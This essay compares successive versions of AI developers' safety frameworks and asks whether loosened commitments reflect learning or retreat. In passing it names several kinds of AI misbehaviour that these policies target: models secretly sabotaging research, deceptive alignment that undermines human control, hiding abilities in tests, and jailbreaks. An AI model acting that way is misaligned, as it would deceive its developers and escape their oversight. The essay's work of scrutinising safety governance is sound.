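Version 2.2 changed a single footnote, and Anthropic called it a minor revision. Under the previous text, the only insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working under the control of a state. The new text excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under the ASL-3 standard.

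The company argued that these insiders mattered little for the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. For biological and similar weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought this was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around the safeguards on almost any question, than from theft. It also said that few employees would be able to steal a model. For automated research, it worried about an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

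An obvious weakness in the argument about weapons is that an insider who stole a model and posted it online would give large numbers of people access to an unguarded model, which is the danger Anthropic describes. Anthropic has to answer that this is very unlikely, and it may be right, but the changelog gives no estimate. The timing could mean either that staff looked more closely at the standard as its first use approached and found that it asked for too much, or that they found they couldn't meet it in time.

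Version 3.4 again addresses malicious insiders, but at a later stage, once AI can automate research. Anthropic recommends that every developer then be able to argue that even employees with the highest level of access could not use its systems to cause a catastrophe. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow it alone.

### One threshold and its many wordings

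The threshold for automated AI research has changed more than any other rule in the RSP. The first version contained only an early guess at what ASL-4 might involve, and Anthropic warned that such guesses would probably differ greatly from the final text.

| Version | What the threshold describes |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (a guess, not yet a rule) | A model whose weights would massively boost a malicious AI programme |
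| 2.0 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically speeding up the growth of effective compute |
| 3.0 | A single threshold, including AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | As before, but the doubling refers to overall AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | As before, but the doubling must show in the actual pace of progress |

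Anthropic's example of a normal year helps show the difference between the last two. In it, developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold total gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Suppose that a shortage of chips would have cut the yearly gain to threefold, but AI brings it back up to ninefold. Without AI, a ninefold gain would have taken two years of threefold gains, so AI has doubled the pace. But progress is no faster than it was before the shortage, so according to version 3.4 this would not cross the threshold.

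Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is supposed to identify the start of dramatic *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds it up further. If the overall pace is steady, it might well stay steady. The definition is reasonable, but the warning would come late. In the example, AI would already be doing half the work behind progress, and the pace could jump as soon as the chip shortage ended. Version 3.4 does allow the company to act on an acceleration it expects but hasn't yet observed, so much depends on how good its forecasts are.

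The updates of April and July 2026 look more like learning than instability. Each answered a specific question people had raised about the text, and Anthropic explained what it had decided and why. It is better to settle such questions before a model is near the threshold than during an argument about whether to release it. The time between changes has also grown since the rewrite, from 37 days to 97 and now to at least 147. Beck and colleagues took a similar slowdown after revisions at the German bank as a sign that people were refining a rule until it worked. Three gaps are hardly enough to show the same at Anthropic.

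The merger in version 3.0 is harder to judge. Two weeks before that version took effect, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of the two research thresholds, which covered entry-level work. It conceded that ruling out this level of capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments that were more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold and kept only one for much greater automation.

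Anthropic kept much of what the lower threshold would have required, though a critic could say that it abandoned the threshold just as its models were about to cross it. The company had already stopped relying on that threshold alone. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report, which assesses the risk that a model might secretly undermine people's work, for every clearly more capable model that followed. Version 3.0 made a similar analysis part of the regular risk reports, so it was now required whether or not anyone agreed that a model had crossed a threshold.

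The policy no longer has an intermediate warning between today's models and the complete replacement of Anthropic's researchers. The company seems to see the gap, since it writes in version 3.4 that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. That would partly restore the structure of version 2.1.

Frequent rewording also makes results harder to compare, even when every new wording is better than the last. If staff judge one model against entry-level work and the next against a doubling of progress, the two results can't show how fast the company is approaching the danger. Anthropic could fix this by reporting results under the old definition for a year or so after each change. These details have begun to matter in practice, because the company activated part of the RSP in November 2026, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk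 inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

### What version 3.0 added

The rewrite made the RSP rely much more on documents that Anthropic produces regularly. Risk reports must describe the dangers the company considers, the evidence about its models, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. They must also explain why the benefits justify that risk, and list noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous report. This last requirement helps protect against quiet weakening, because the company may depart from safeguards it has described but must track and report noteworthy departures.

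Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. They receive an almost unredacted report and have 30 days to publish comments, including on whether the company has redacted too much. Anthropic calls this an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. The April update let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review and approve the reviewer, and the July update allowed several reviewers to divide a report between them. METR published a review of one section in October 2026.

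Anthropic says the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are not hard commitments, but that it will grade its progress openly and try not to make a goal less ambitious just because it can't achieve it. The Roadmap contained eight goals in spring 2026. The table shows how Anthropic graded them by 19 October:

| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| Report on data retention | Completed on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
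| "Moonshot" security research | First phase postponed from 15 May to 30 September; "broadly achieved" |
| Policy proposals for governments | Completed in July; two new policy goals replaced it |
| Better internal red-teaming | Completed on 6 October, almost three months early |
| Training in line with Claude's constitution | Due on 1 October; partly met, then retired |
| General security improvements | Due in July 2027; Anthropic added data centres and platform security |
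| Automated investigation of attacks | Due in January 2027 |
| Monitoring of all critical AI development | Due in January 2027 |

This is a good record, but Anthropic set the goals and assessed its own work. GovAI considers the Roadmap and risk reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

The red-teaming result is the most convincing, because Anthropic decided in advance what would count as success. It aimed to build an internal method that found at least as many ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as outsiders who were offered rewards. Anthropic tested an automated system on eight questions against three generations of safeguards. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

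"Broadly achieved" is a looser grade. One moonshot project that received it was a prototype of Anthropic's main research systems under extreme security. The company built the prototype and measured how much the restrictions slowed people down, but did little work on the physical security it would need. The project's delay was better explained than most. Anthropic moved the staff to more ordinary security work, which it thought would do more good in the near term, and said so at the time.

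The goal most relevant to whether safety rules become rigid concerns Claude's *constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. As part of this goal, staff checked a representative sample of training data against the constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later check of another sample also found nothing.

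This is the clearest case in Anthropic's records of a company dropping a safety activity because it seemed useless. The evidence is better than a few years without an accident, since staff compared the check directly with the reviews it duplicated. But two reviews that look for the same signs will miss the same problems. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many items were checked, which the Roadmap doesn't say. Finding nothing in 300 items is compatible with a problem rate as high as 1%, compared with 0.01% for 30,000 items.

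Anthropic also changed a deadline attached to this goal. In the May version of its Roadmap, Anthropic promised simply to keep the public constitution up to date, and a fuller version set a limit of 90 days after relevant internal changes. Since July, the 90 days have run from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic rewrites the constitution in January and deploys a model trained on it in June, the public may now wait until September instead of April. Anthropic logged the change and called it a clarification, but it makes the deadline later.

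### Why length and counts mislead

The first RSP had at least 22 pages, including its appendices. Version 3.4 has 21, almost four of which are the changelog. By page count, the policy has become slightly shorter over eight updates, contrary to what the accumulation view predicts.

The work the RSP requires has almost certainly grown. A few of its paragraphs require Anthropic to assess each danger and explain its reasoning, and these led to more than sixty pages on a single threat in the company's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic also maintains the Roadmap, as well as a separate framework for legal requirements and a breach-reporting policy that it expanded in February 2026. The RSP's page count includes none of this material.

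Counting rules has a different problem, since it gives every change the same weight. The footnote on insiders, which altered which attackers the company had to stop, counts as one revision. So does the July change that lets several outside reviewers split a report, which was mostly a matter of convenience. New rules vary just as much. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted something from a public risk report, which its previous report had already done. Writing a practice down makes it harder to abandon, but adds no work when the rule takes effect.

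It would be more useful to check whether the text still matches what the company does, and outsiders can do this in a few places. The Roadmap's section on current capabilities and safeguards is still dated 22 February 2026, and its wording in October was the same as in May. The part on automated research still refers to a project on "provable inference", although the update log says Anthropic no longer uses that name.

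The RSP has similar leftovers. Version 3.4 summarizes Anthropic's plans, drawing partly on the Roadmap. The summary still lists better internal red-teaming as something Anthropic will do, although the company finished that goal in October. It also lists systematic assessments of Claude's behavior, which Anthropic still carries out even though the Roadmap goal behind them no longer exists. The summary states that it creates no separate commitments, so it is unclear what would require Anthropic to continue the assessments.

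These leftovers are minor, and most are less than two months old. They are also what one would expect early in ossification, because Anthropic keeps revising the passages people argue about while the text around them goes out of date. The next version of the RSP will show whether Anthropic updates that text too.

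## How safety frameworks changed at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework once since 2023, and Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework three times. Like Anthropic, both companies have added more provisions than they have removed. They have also replaced some fixed numbers and automatic duties with judgement, so their frameworks have become more elaborate but not always stricter.

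### OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. Staff were to rate each risk low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if every risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could continue developing a model only if every risk was high or lower.

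Staff were to get the rating with safeguards by repeating the same tests on the protected model. OpenAI later called this approach "flawed". One problem is that a model trained to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on a test of such questions, even if a user who gets round the refusals can still use all its abilities.

### Risk categories added and dropped

In April 2025, version 2 divided risks into *Tracked Categories*, which have thresholds and required tests, and *Research Categories*, which OpenAI only studies for now. In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet laws in California and the European Union.

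| Risk | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Second framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Covered |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research | Covered, but without specific risk tiers |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Dropped | Covered as "harmful manipulation" |
| AI improving itself | Tracked under autonomy | Tracked separately | Part of "loss of control" |
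| Models copying themselves and surviving unaided | Tracked under autonomy | Research | Part of "loss of control" |
| Models hiding their abilities in tests | Not listed | Research | Part of "loss of control" |

OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that this made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. The second framework covers persuasion again, but OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory" and has set no risk tiers for it. The company still does not require testing for manipulation before release, preferring to watch for it afterward.

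### Twelve logged changes

OpenAI listed twelve key changes in version 2. Classified by their main effect, they are:

- *Additions (4):* criteria for choosing which risks to track; the Research Categories; safeguard guidelines for each risk; and the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports.
- *Clarifications (5):* how abilities, risks and safeguards relate; what High and Critical mean; how to draw out a model's full ability; how to judge safeguards; and who decides what.
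- *Relaxations (1):* a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.
- *Removals (2):* the dropped and downgraded risk categories, and yearly safety drills.

Three of the "clarifications" could arguably be called relaxations. The new way of judging safeguards is more sensible than repeating a test that the model has learned to refuse, but it replaced a maximum risk rating with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves far more to the company's judgement. The changes on drawing out a model's ability and on governance also weakened the company's duties. If we count all three as relaxations, half of the twelve changes loosened or removed something.

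In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described the revision as setting stronger requirements for minimising risk. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new structure was more sensible, and he welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But he thought it wasn't "much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards didn't specify how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. Both descriptions can be right, since a company can describe the right kind of evidence without committing to a standard.

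### What the log left out

The two texts differ in ways that the log doesn't mention:

| Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Tests before each covered release, and during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify them |
| Tests on versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse | Fine-tuning mentioned only as an example, for models whose weights OpenAI will release |
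| A monthly report to leadership and the board, unless they change the interval | No regular report |
| Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a launch warrants it and testers are available |
| Leadership consults the board before appointing the Safety Advisory Group | Leadership appoints the group |
| The board receives documents without having to ask | A board committee can see the processes and require reports |

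OpenAI called its list "key changes", so it did not claim that the list was complete. Some of the changes it left out strengthened the framework, such as version 2's review of the framework at least once a year and its procedure for employees to report suspected breaches. But all six changes in the table weakened a duty, and four of them concerned information going to the board or to people outside the company. Leaving out those six made it look as if OpenAI had loosened the framework less than it had.

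OpenAI loosened some thresholds and tightened others. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework rated a model Critical if it could help anyone at all create a known biological weapon, and OpenAI could not continue developing such a model without strong safeguards. Version 2 omits this condition from its Critical level. It also has no threshold for a model that can survive and copy itself without help, which the beta rated Critical.

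The cyber threshold became easier to reach. Under the beta, a model was critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. Version 2 requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under both versions, a model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given a general instruction.

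This rewording had practical consequences in 2026, when OpenAI designated Astra Critical and described the model as able to attack many well-protected systems. That description matches the newer wording but falls well short of all software, so under the beta Astra would probably have had to qualify through the alternative condition. The change attracted little notice, but it may have brought stronger safeguards into force sooner.

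### If a competitor takes more risk

The clause on competitors applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that its own precautions then achieve less, because people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. It may then require weaker safeguards, but only if it rigorously confirms what the other developer has done and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

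These conditions are fairly strict as written, but the comparison with the competitor is a weak limit. Suppose the competitor's safeguards stop 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 30% and still be more protective than the competitor. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

Competitors can also affect a release outside this clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. Version 2 doesn't require OpenAI to disclose how much weight this had, so the public might never learn that a competitor's carelessness had influenced a decision, even if OpenAI followed the clause.

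Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in version 2.0 of its framework, where it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. This reservation is vaguer than OpenAI's clause and did not require the company to announce a change.

### A Critical model under the old text

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. Version 2 described safeguards and security controls only for High models. OpenAI's guideline for Critical models was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

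On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra. It paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and let other work continue. On 18 August it was still rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August and formally designated Astra Critical on 1 September. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

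Whether OpenAI followed its own guideline depends on how one reads it. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, because it had not yet published a Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that the guideline required a halt only once the company had concluded that the model was Critical, and that by September it had specified the safeguards in its public posts. The promised update was supposed to settle this sort of question in advance.

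OpenAI did write new rules that summer, outside the framework. All model-generated code must now run in a more strongly isolated environment. OpenAI also requires monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

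This last rule depends on people reacting quickly under pressure. The beta had called for safety drills at least once a year to build this "muscle memory", but version 2 gave them a lower priority in favour of continuous red-teaming. Unlike red-teaming, which tests whether a safeguard can fail, a drill tests whether staff know what to do when it does. The framework no longer requires drills, though OpenAI may rehearse the new procedure anyway.

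Version 2 still appears to be in force. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, nineteen months after the revision, was organised around version 2's three Tracked Categories. The yearly review may have taken place without leading to a change. But the framework has fallen behind the company's practice, because it omits the most important safety rules that OpenAI adopted in 2026.

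### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind has revised its framework at a steadier pace, with gaps of 263, 230 and 207 days. The framework is built around *Critical Capability Levels*, the company's name for capability thresholds. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the first version, from 17 May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. The main changes since then are:

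| Version | Added | Clarified | Relaxed or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Deceptive alignment; recommended security for each threshold; a standard procedure for deployment safeguards; chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | None listed | Autonomy as a separate domain; a numerical testing interval |
| 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Harmful manipulation; safety reviews for large internal deployments that pose AI research risks | Threshold definitions; risk assessment | None listed |
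| 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Tracked Capability Levels; a stricter security standard; a governance section | Glossary; risk management section; misalignment merged with AI research risks | None listed |

By this count, the company made nine additions, five clarifications, one relaxation and one removal. One of the additions was deceptive alignment, the danger that a model deliberately undermines human control while appearing to cooperate. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes strategies for detecting and monitoring it. This addition partly made up for the loss of the autonomy domain, since an autonomous model is more dangerous if it is also working against its developer. But a person could deliberately set up a model to acquire resources and copy itself, and that model would not need to deceive anyone.

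The safeguard wording became longer and more demanding. The first version listed possible levels of security and deployment protection but did not specify which ones each threshold would require. Version 2.0 recommended a security level for each threshold. It also introduced a pre-release review of a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Version 3.0 extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. A company might use such a model for months without releasing it, so a review required only before release would come too late.

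Some of the clarifications could have loosened the rules without appearing to. Google DeepMind (2025) said that version 3.0 "sharpened" its threshold definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict governance. A sharper definition can also exclude cases that a vaguer one would have covered. The company said it would continue to apply safeguards before a model reached a threshold, which would limit the effect of any such exclusion. Seven months later, it added Tracked Capability Levels below the critical ones, so the framework now formally covers lesser dangers.

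The three largest developers have changed these lower levels in different ways. OpenAI removed its unused low and medium levels, and Anthropic merged its two AI research thresholds. Google DeepMind added an earlier level, which gives more warning but also requires staff to make more determinations. It is too soon to tell whether those determinations will be useful.

The developers also disagree about which risks belong in a framework. OpenAI dropped persuasion five months before Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, and downgraded nuclear and radiological weapons two months after Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover them. If developers were all steadily learning from experience which rules were useful, we would expect them to agree more. The two companies may have learned different things, but at least one of them is probably wrong about persuasion.

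*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis of the latest version, judges it an improvement overall, especially for its new levels and stricter security standard. But it finds the governance section thin and says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Version 3.1 was the only one that Google DeepMind published without a press release. The company instead described the change in a section added to its September 2025 announcement, where people who had already read the announcement were unlikely to see it.

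### Other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies. Judging by the policy versions it includes, the list dates from between September 2025 and February 2026. Only the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have version numbers, but the other nine developers may also have changed theirs.

xAI shows why. It published a draft in February 2025 and planned to finish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published its Risk Management Framework in August. The new text added numerical limits, including one based on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI set the acceptable rate of dishonesty at less than one in two. A model could therefore lie in 49% of cases and still pass.

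The remaining eight are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Nvidia. METR lists no revisions by any of them, but that is not enough to conclude that their policies are unchanged. An unchanged policy would not by itself be a sign of neglect.

Some safety policies include conditions for their own revision. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promised in 2024 to add a full set of tests for dangerous abilities to its policy once one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Leading models passed that score long ago. If one of Magic's models has too, leaving the policy unchanged would break the promise, but it would be reasonable if the company has trained no such model. Other developers could make neglect easier to detect by including similar conditions in their policies.

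### Studies across companies

METR compares the policies by the elements they share, such as capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found in the twelve frameworks for each criterion would have scored 52%.

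This suggests that the frameworks lack useful provisions and that companies could improve them just by copying one another. But companies score higher for including a provision, and the score doesn't measure whether staff follow it or whether it is still useful. A framework's score could therefore rise every year while its rules became more rigid.

The study that comes closest to measuring adherence is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They scored the public conduct of sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on eight commitments that companies made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

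The security scores are hard to interpret because a company may have good reasons not to publish how it protects its models. The commitments were also broader than the frameworks and separate from them, so a high score doesn't show that OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework. Neither study compares successive versions of the same policy, so they can't show whether developers follow their rules more or less closely as they add more of them.

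### Growth and loosening together

The main changes in the two companies' revisions were thirteen additions, ten clarifications, two relaxations and three removals. By this count, the frameworks mostly grew. Counting the three disputed OpenAI entries as relaxations would raise the number of relaxations from two to five. Also including the six changes missing from OpenAI's log would bring the combined total of relaxations and removals to fourteen, slightly more than the additions. Simplification is rare under either count. The clearest example is OpenAI's deletion of two unused risk levels.

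These totals come from a closer comparison of OpenAI's two full texts than of Google DeepMind's four. A line-by-line comparison of Google DeepMind's versions would probably find more changes of every kind, so the counts can't show which company has loosened its framework more.

The most consistent change is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all dropped their fixed testing intervals. OpenAI's beta framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Anthropic's first policy called for them whenever it grew fourfold. Google DeepMind aimed to test whenever effective compute grew sixfold, but version 2.0 of its framework instead called for testing its most powerful models "regularly".

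Companies had a good reason to stop relying on these numbers, because a model could become much more dangerous before it reached the next compute interval. OpenAI pointed out in version 2 that advances in reasoning allowed models to gain new abilities with less additional training than before. Companies could have kept the old interval as a minimum and added tests for other kinds of progress. Instead, they dropped it, which removed a rule that was becoming outdated but also gave up a requirement that was easy to check.

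## Whether dropping a safety commitment is learning or retreat

When a developer drops a safety rule, it usually says the rule worked badly, while critics suspect the rule had become inconvenient. The biggest dispute of this kind is over version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, which dropped the company's promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a long defence of it on the day it took effect, 24 February 2026. He is unusually frank about how the old rules affected the people who worked under them. But he had pushed for the change for a year, and outsiders can check little of his account.

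### Karnofsky's case against rigid promises

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea behind policies like the RSP. He wanted these policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never a core aim.

He argues that a promise about the future helps only if its writers correctly guess what will be useful. If they guess wrong, the promise makes it harder to do the right thing later. He thinks this happened at Anthropic.

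One problem was misdirected effort. Staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought that even technically skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal a model, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company probably met even without the measure it emphasised most, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Because model files are so large, this limit makes them slow to steal. He calls it a reasonable bet, but he worries that concentrating on a few measures left too little time for small, dull improvements that would have protected against many kinds of attack.

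Karnofsky also warns that people who find a rule unreasonable will try to comply with its letter and ignore its purpose. He gives no example from Anthropic, so this part of his case is more a prediction than a finding.

Karnofsky's most important claim is that the old RSP put pressure on risk assessments. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, people generally understood that the company would have to protect it from theft by governments. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Staff therefore knew that concluding a model had crossed one could do the company great damage, and Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable judgements,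 but he feared that the pressure would grow.

Such pressure can do a lot of harm when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects models to spend a long time in this "grey zone". A company that has to pause as soon as its model enters the zone will struggle to persuade others that the danger is real, and its staff will always have a respectable argument that the model hasn't entered it yet.

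### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky credits the old RSP with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak on subjects such as biological weapons. Researchers prioritized the necessary classifiers largely because of the policy. Other teams had to fit the classifiers into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap, handle complaints about harmless requests they had blocked, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and get partners who sold the models to run the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities, and Karnofsky thinks they cooperated because everyone knew the company had publicly adopted the goal. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

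Writing a public report on the ASL-3 safeguards also helped. Staff had to collect information from across the company, which showed them where their defences were weakest. Afterwards, when someone proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues would point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update.

The jailbreak success is awkward for Karnofsky's argument, because a fairly rigid rule produced it. Anthropic's earlier policy barred the company from deploying a model that had passed the relevant threshold without the required safeguards. Karnofsky replies that the rule worked because its goal was ambitious but achievable, just as a runner goes faster when aiming for a personal best than for a world record. He expects the goals in the new Frontier Safety Roadmap to work the same way, with embarrassment and poor performance reviews as the penalty for missing them. Anthropic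 met its red-teaming goal early, which supports his view, but that goal did not require the company to hold back a product.

### The critics and the replies

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed the rewrite for the research organisation GovAI, had a rather negative view of it at first but ended with a more positive one. Their main concern was that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. A risk report in which the company admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead would not have the same effect.

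They were less worried than other critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The promise had also always included an escape clause. In the first RSP, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 extended it to any case in which a competitor was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

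This history makes the change look smaller, but the rewrite also reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, which will be most of the time, the default now favours carrying on over caution.

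Williams and Freund say that Anthropic lost some people's trust because it had let them believe the promise was binding. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression, but he objects to treating every loosened rule as a betrayal, since people who expect that reaction will avoid admitting mistakes. He wants critics to ask whether the new rule is better. That is reasonable for a rule about testing methods, but the purpose of a promise to pause is to bind the company when breaking it looks attractive. If the company can drop the promise for good reasons, outsiders have to trust its judgement of those reasons.

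The two researchers also feared that other companies would copy the loosening without the new reports and goals. Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would ever slow down much because of such a policy, so he sees little harm in saying so. It is too early to know who is right about imitation. OpenAI added its own clause on competitors ten months before Anthropic released version 3.0, so at least that loosening can't be a copy.

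Their objection that Anthropic now sets and grades its own goals has weakened somewhat since METR began publishing outside reviews. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, so readers got an independent opinion but only part of the basis for it.

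Williams and Freund compared three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred dropping it, because relying on the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its own models added little to the overall danger. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level. They also thought that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

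Other critics reject the strategy behind the rewrite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the standard Anthropic wants competitors to match "woefully inadequate". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. Karnofsky expected that a company that paused alone would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. People who disagree about pausing will also disagree about the dropped promise, however well Anthropic documents its reasons.

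### Four tests

Even so, outsiders can judge how a company went about dropping a rule. Four questions help:

- *Did anyone document the rule's failure before it became costly to follow?* A company can always find faults in a rule that is about to delay a launch, so earlier complaints are better evidence.
- *Did something replace the rule's function?* A bad rule may still be the only protection against a real danger.
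- *Did the change come well before the rule would bind, or just as it was about to?* A late change is more suspicious, though it proves nothing by itself.
- *Who checked the decision?* The people whose work the rule would have delayed shouldn't be the only ones to judge it.

Applied to three of Anthropic's changes, they give quite different results:

| | Longer test interval, October 2024 | Insider exclusion, May 2025 | Dropped pause promise, February 2026 |
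|---|---|---|---|
| Failure documented first? | Only in a review published with the change | No public record | Karnofsky argued for the change inside Anthropic for a year |
| Function replaced? | Mostly | Not at the time | Partly |
| Timing | After Anthropic missed a deadline by three days | Eight days before the first release under the standard | Less than nine months before Anthropic met the new threshold |
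| Who checked? | Anthropic | No known outside review | Readers of private drafts before; GovAI and others after |

The longer test interval looks mostly like learning. The change came late, but such a short delay gave Anthropic little reason to retreat, and the policy kept its separate trigger based on effective compute. The main weakness is that nobody outside the company checked the result.

The insider exclusion looks more like retreat. Karnofsky's later account suggests that, besides the reasons in its changelog, Anthropic added the new footnote because staff disagreed about what the standard required. The footnote settled the matter in favour of a reading that Anthropic could meet, just before it needed to meet it. The old requirement may well have been unreasonable, but the company did not replace it at the time. Its Roadmap goal of monitoring all critical AI development, including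 for suspicious behaviour by insiders, is due only in January 2027, twenty months after the change.

The pause promise is the hardest case to classify as learning or retreat because it had several purposes. It put pressure on staff to build safeguards, and the Roadmap now provides some of that pressure. The public was also supposed to learn from it when models became dangerous, and the risk reports may serve that purpose better. But nothing in the new policy unconditionally stops the company from deploying a model it considers too dangerous.

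Karnofsky spent a year pushing for the change, which suggests that Anthropic did not invent its reasons at the last minute. But if he is right that the promise was distorting safety work every day, Anthropic kept a harmful rule for a year because changing it was so difficult. This is the closest the RSP has come to becoming rigid, and it affected the rule that outsiders most wanted to be hard to change.

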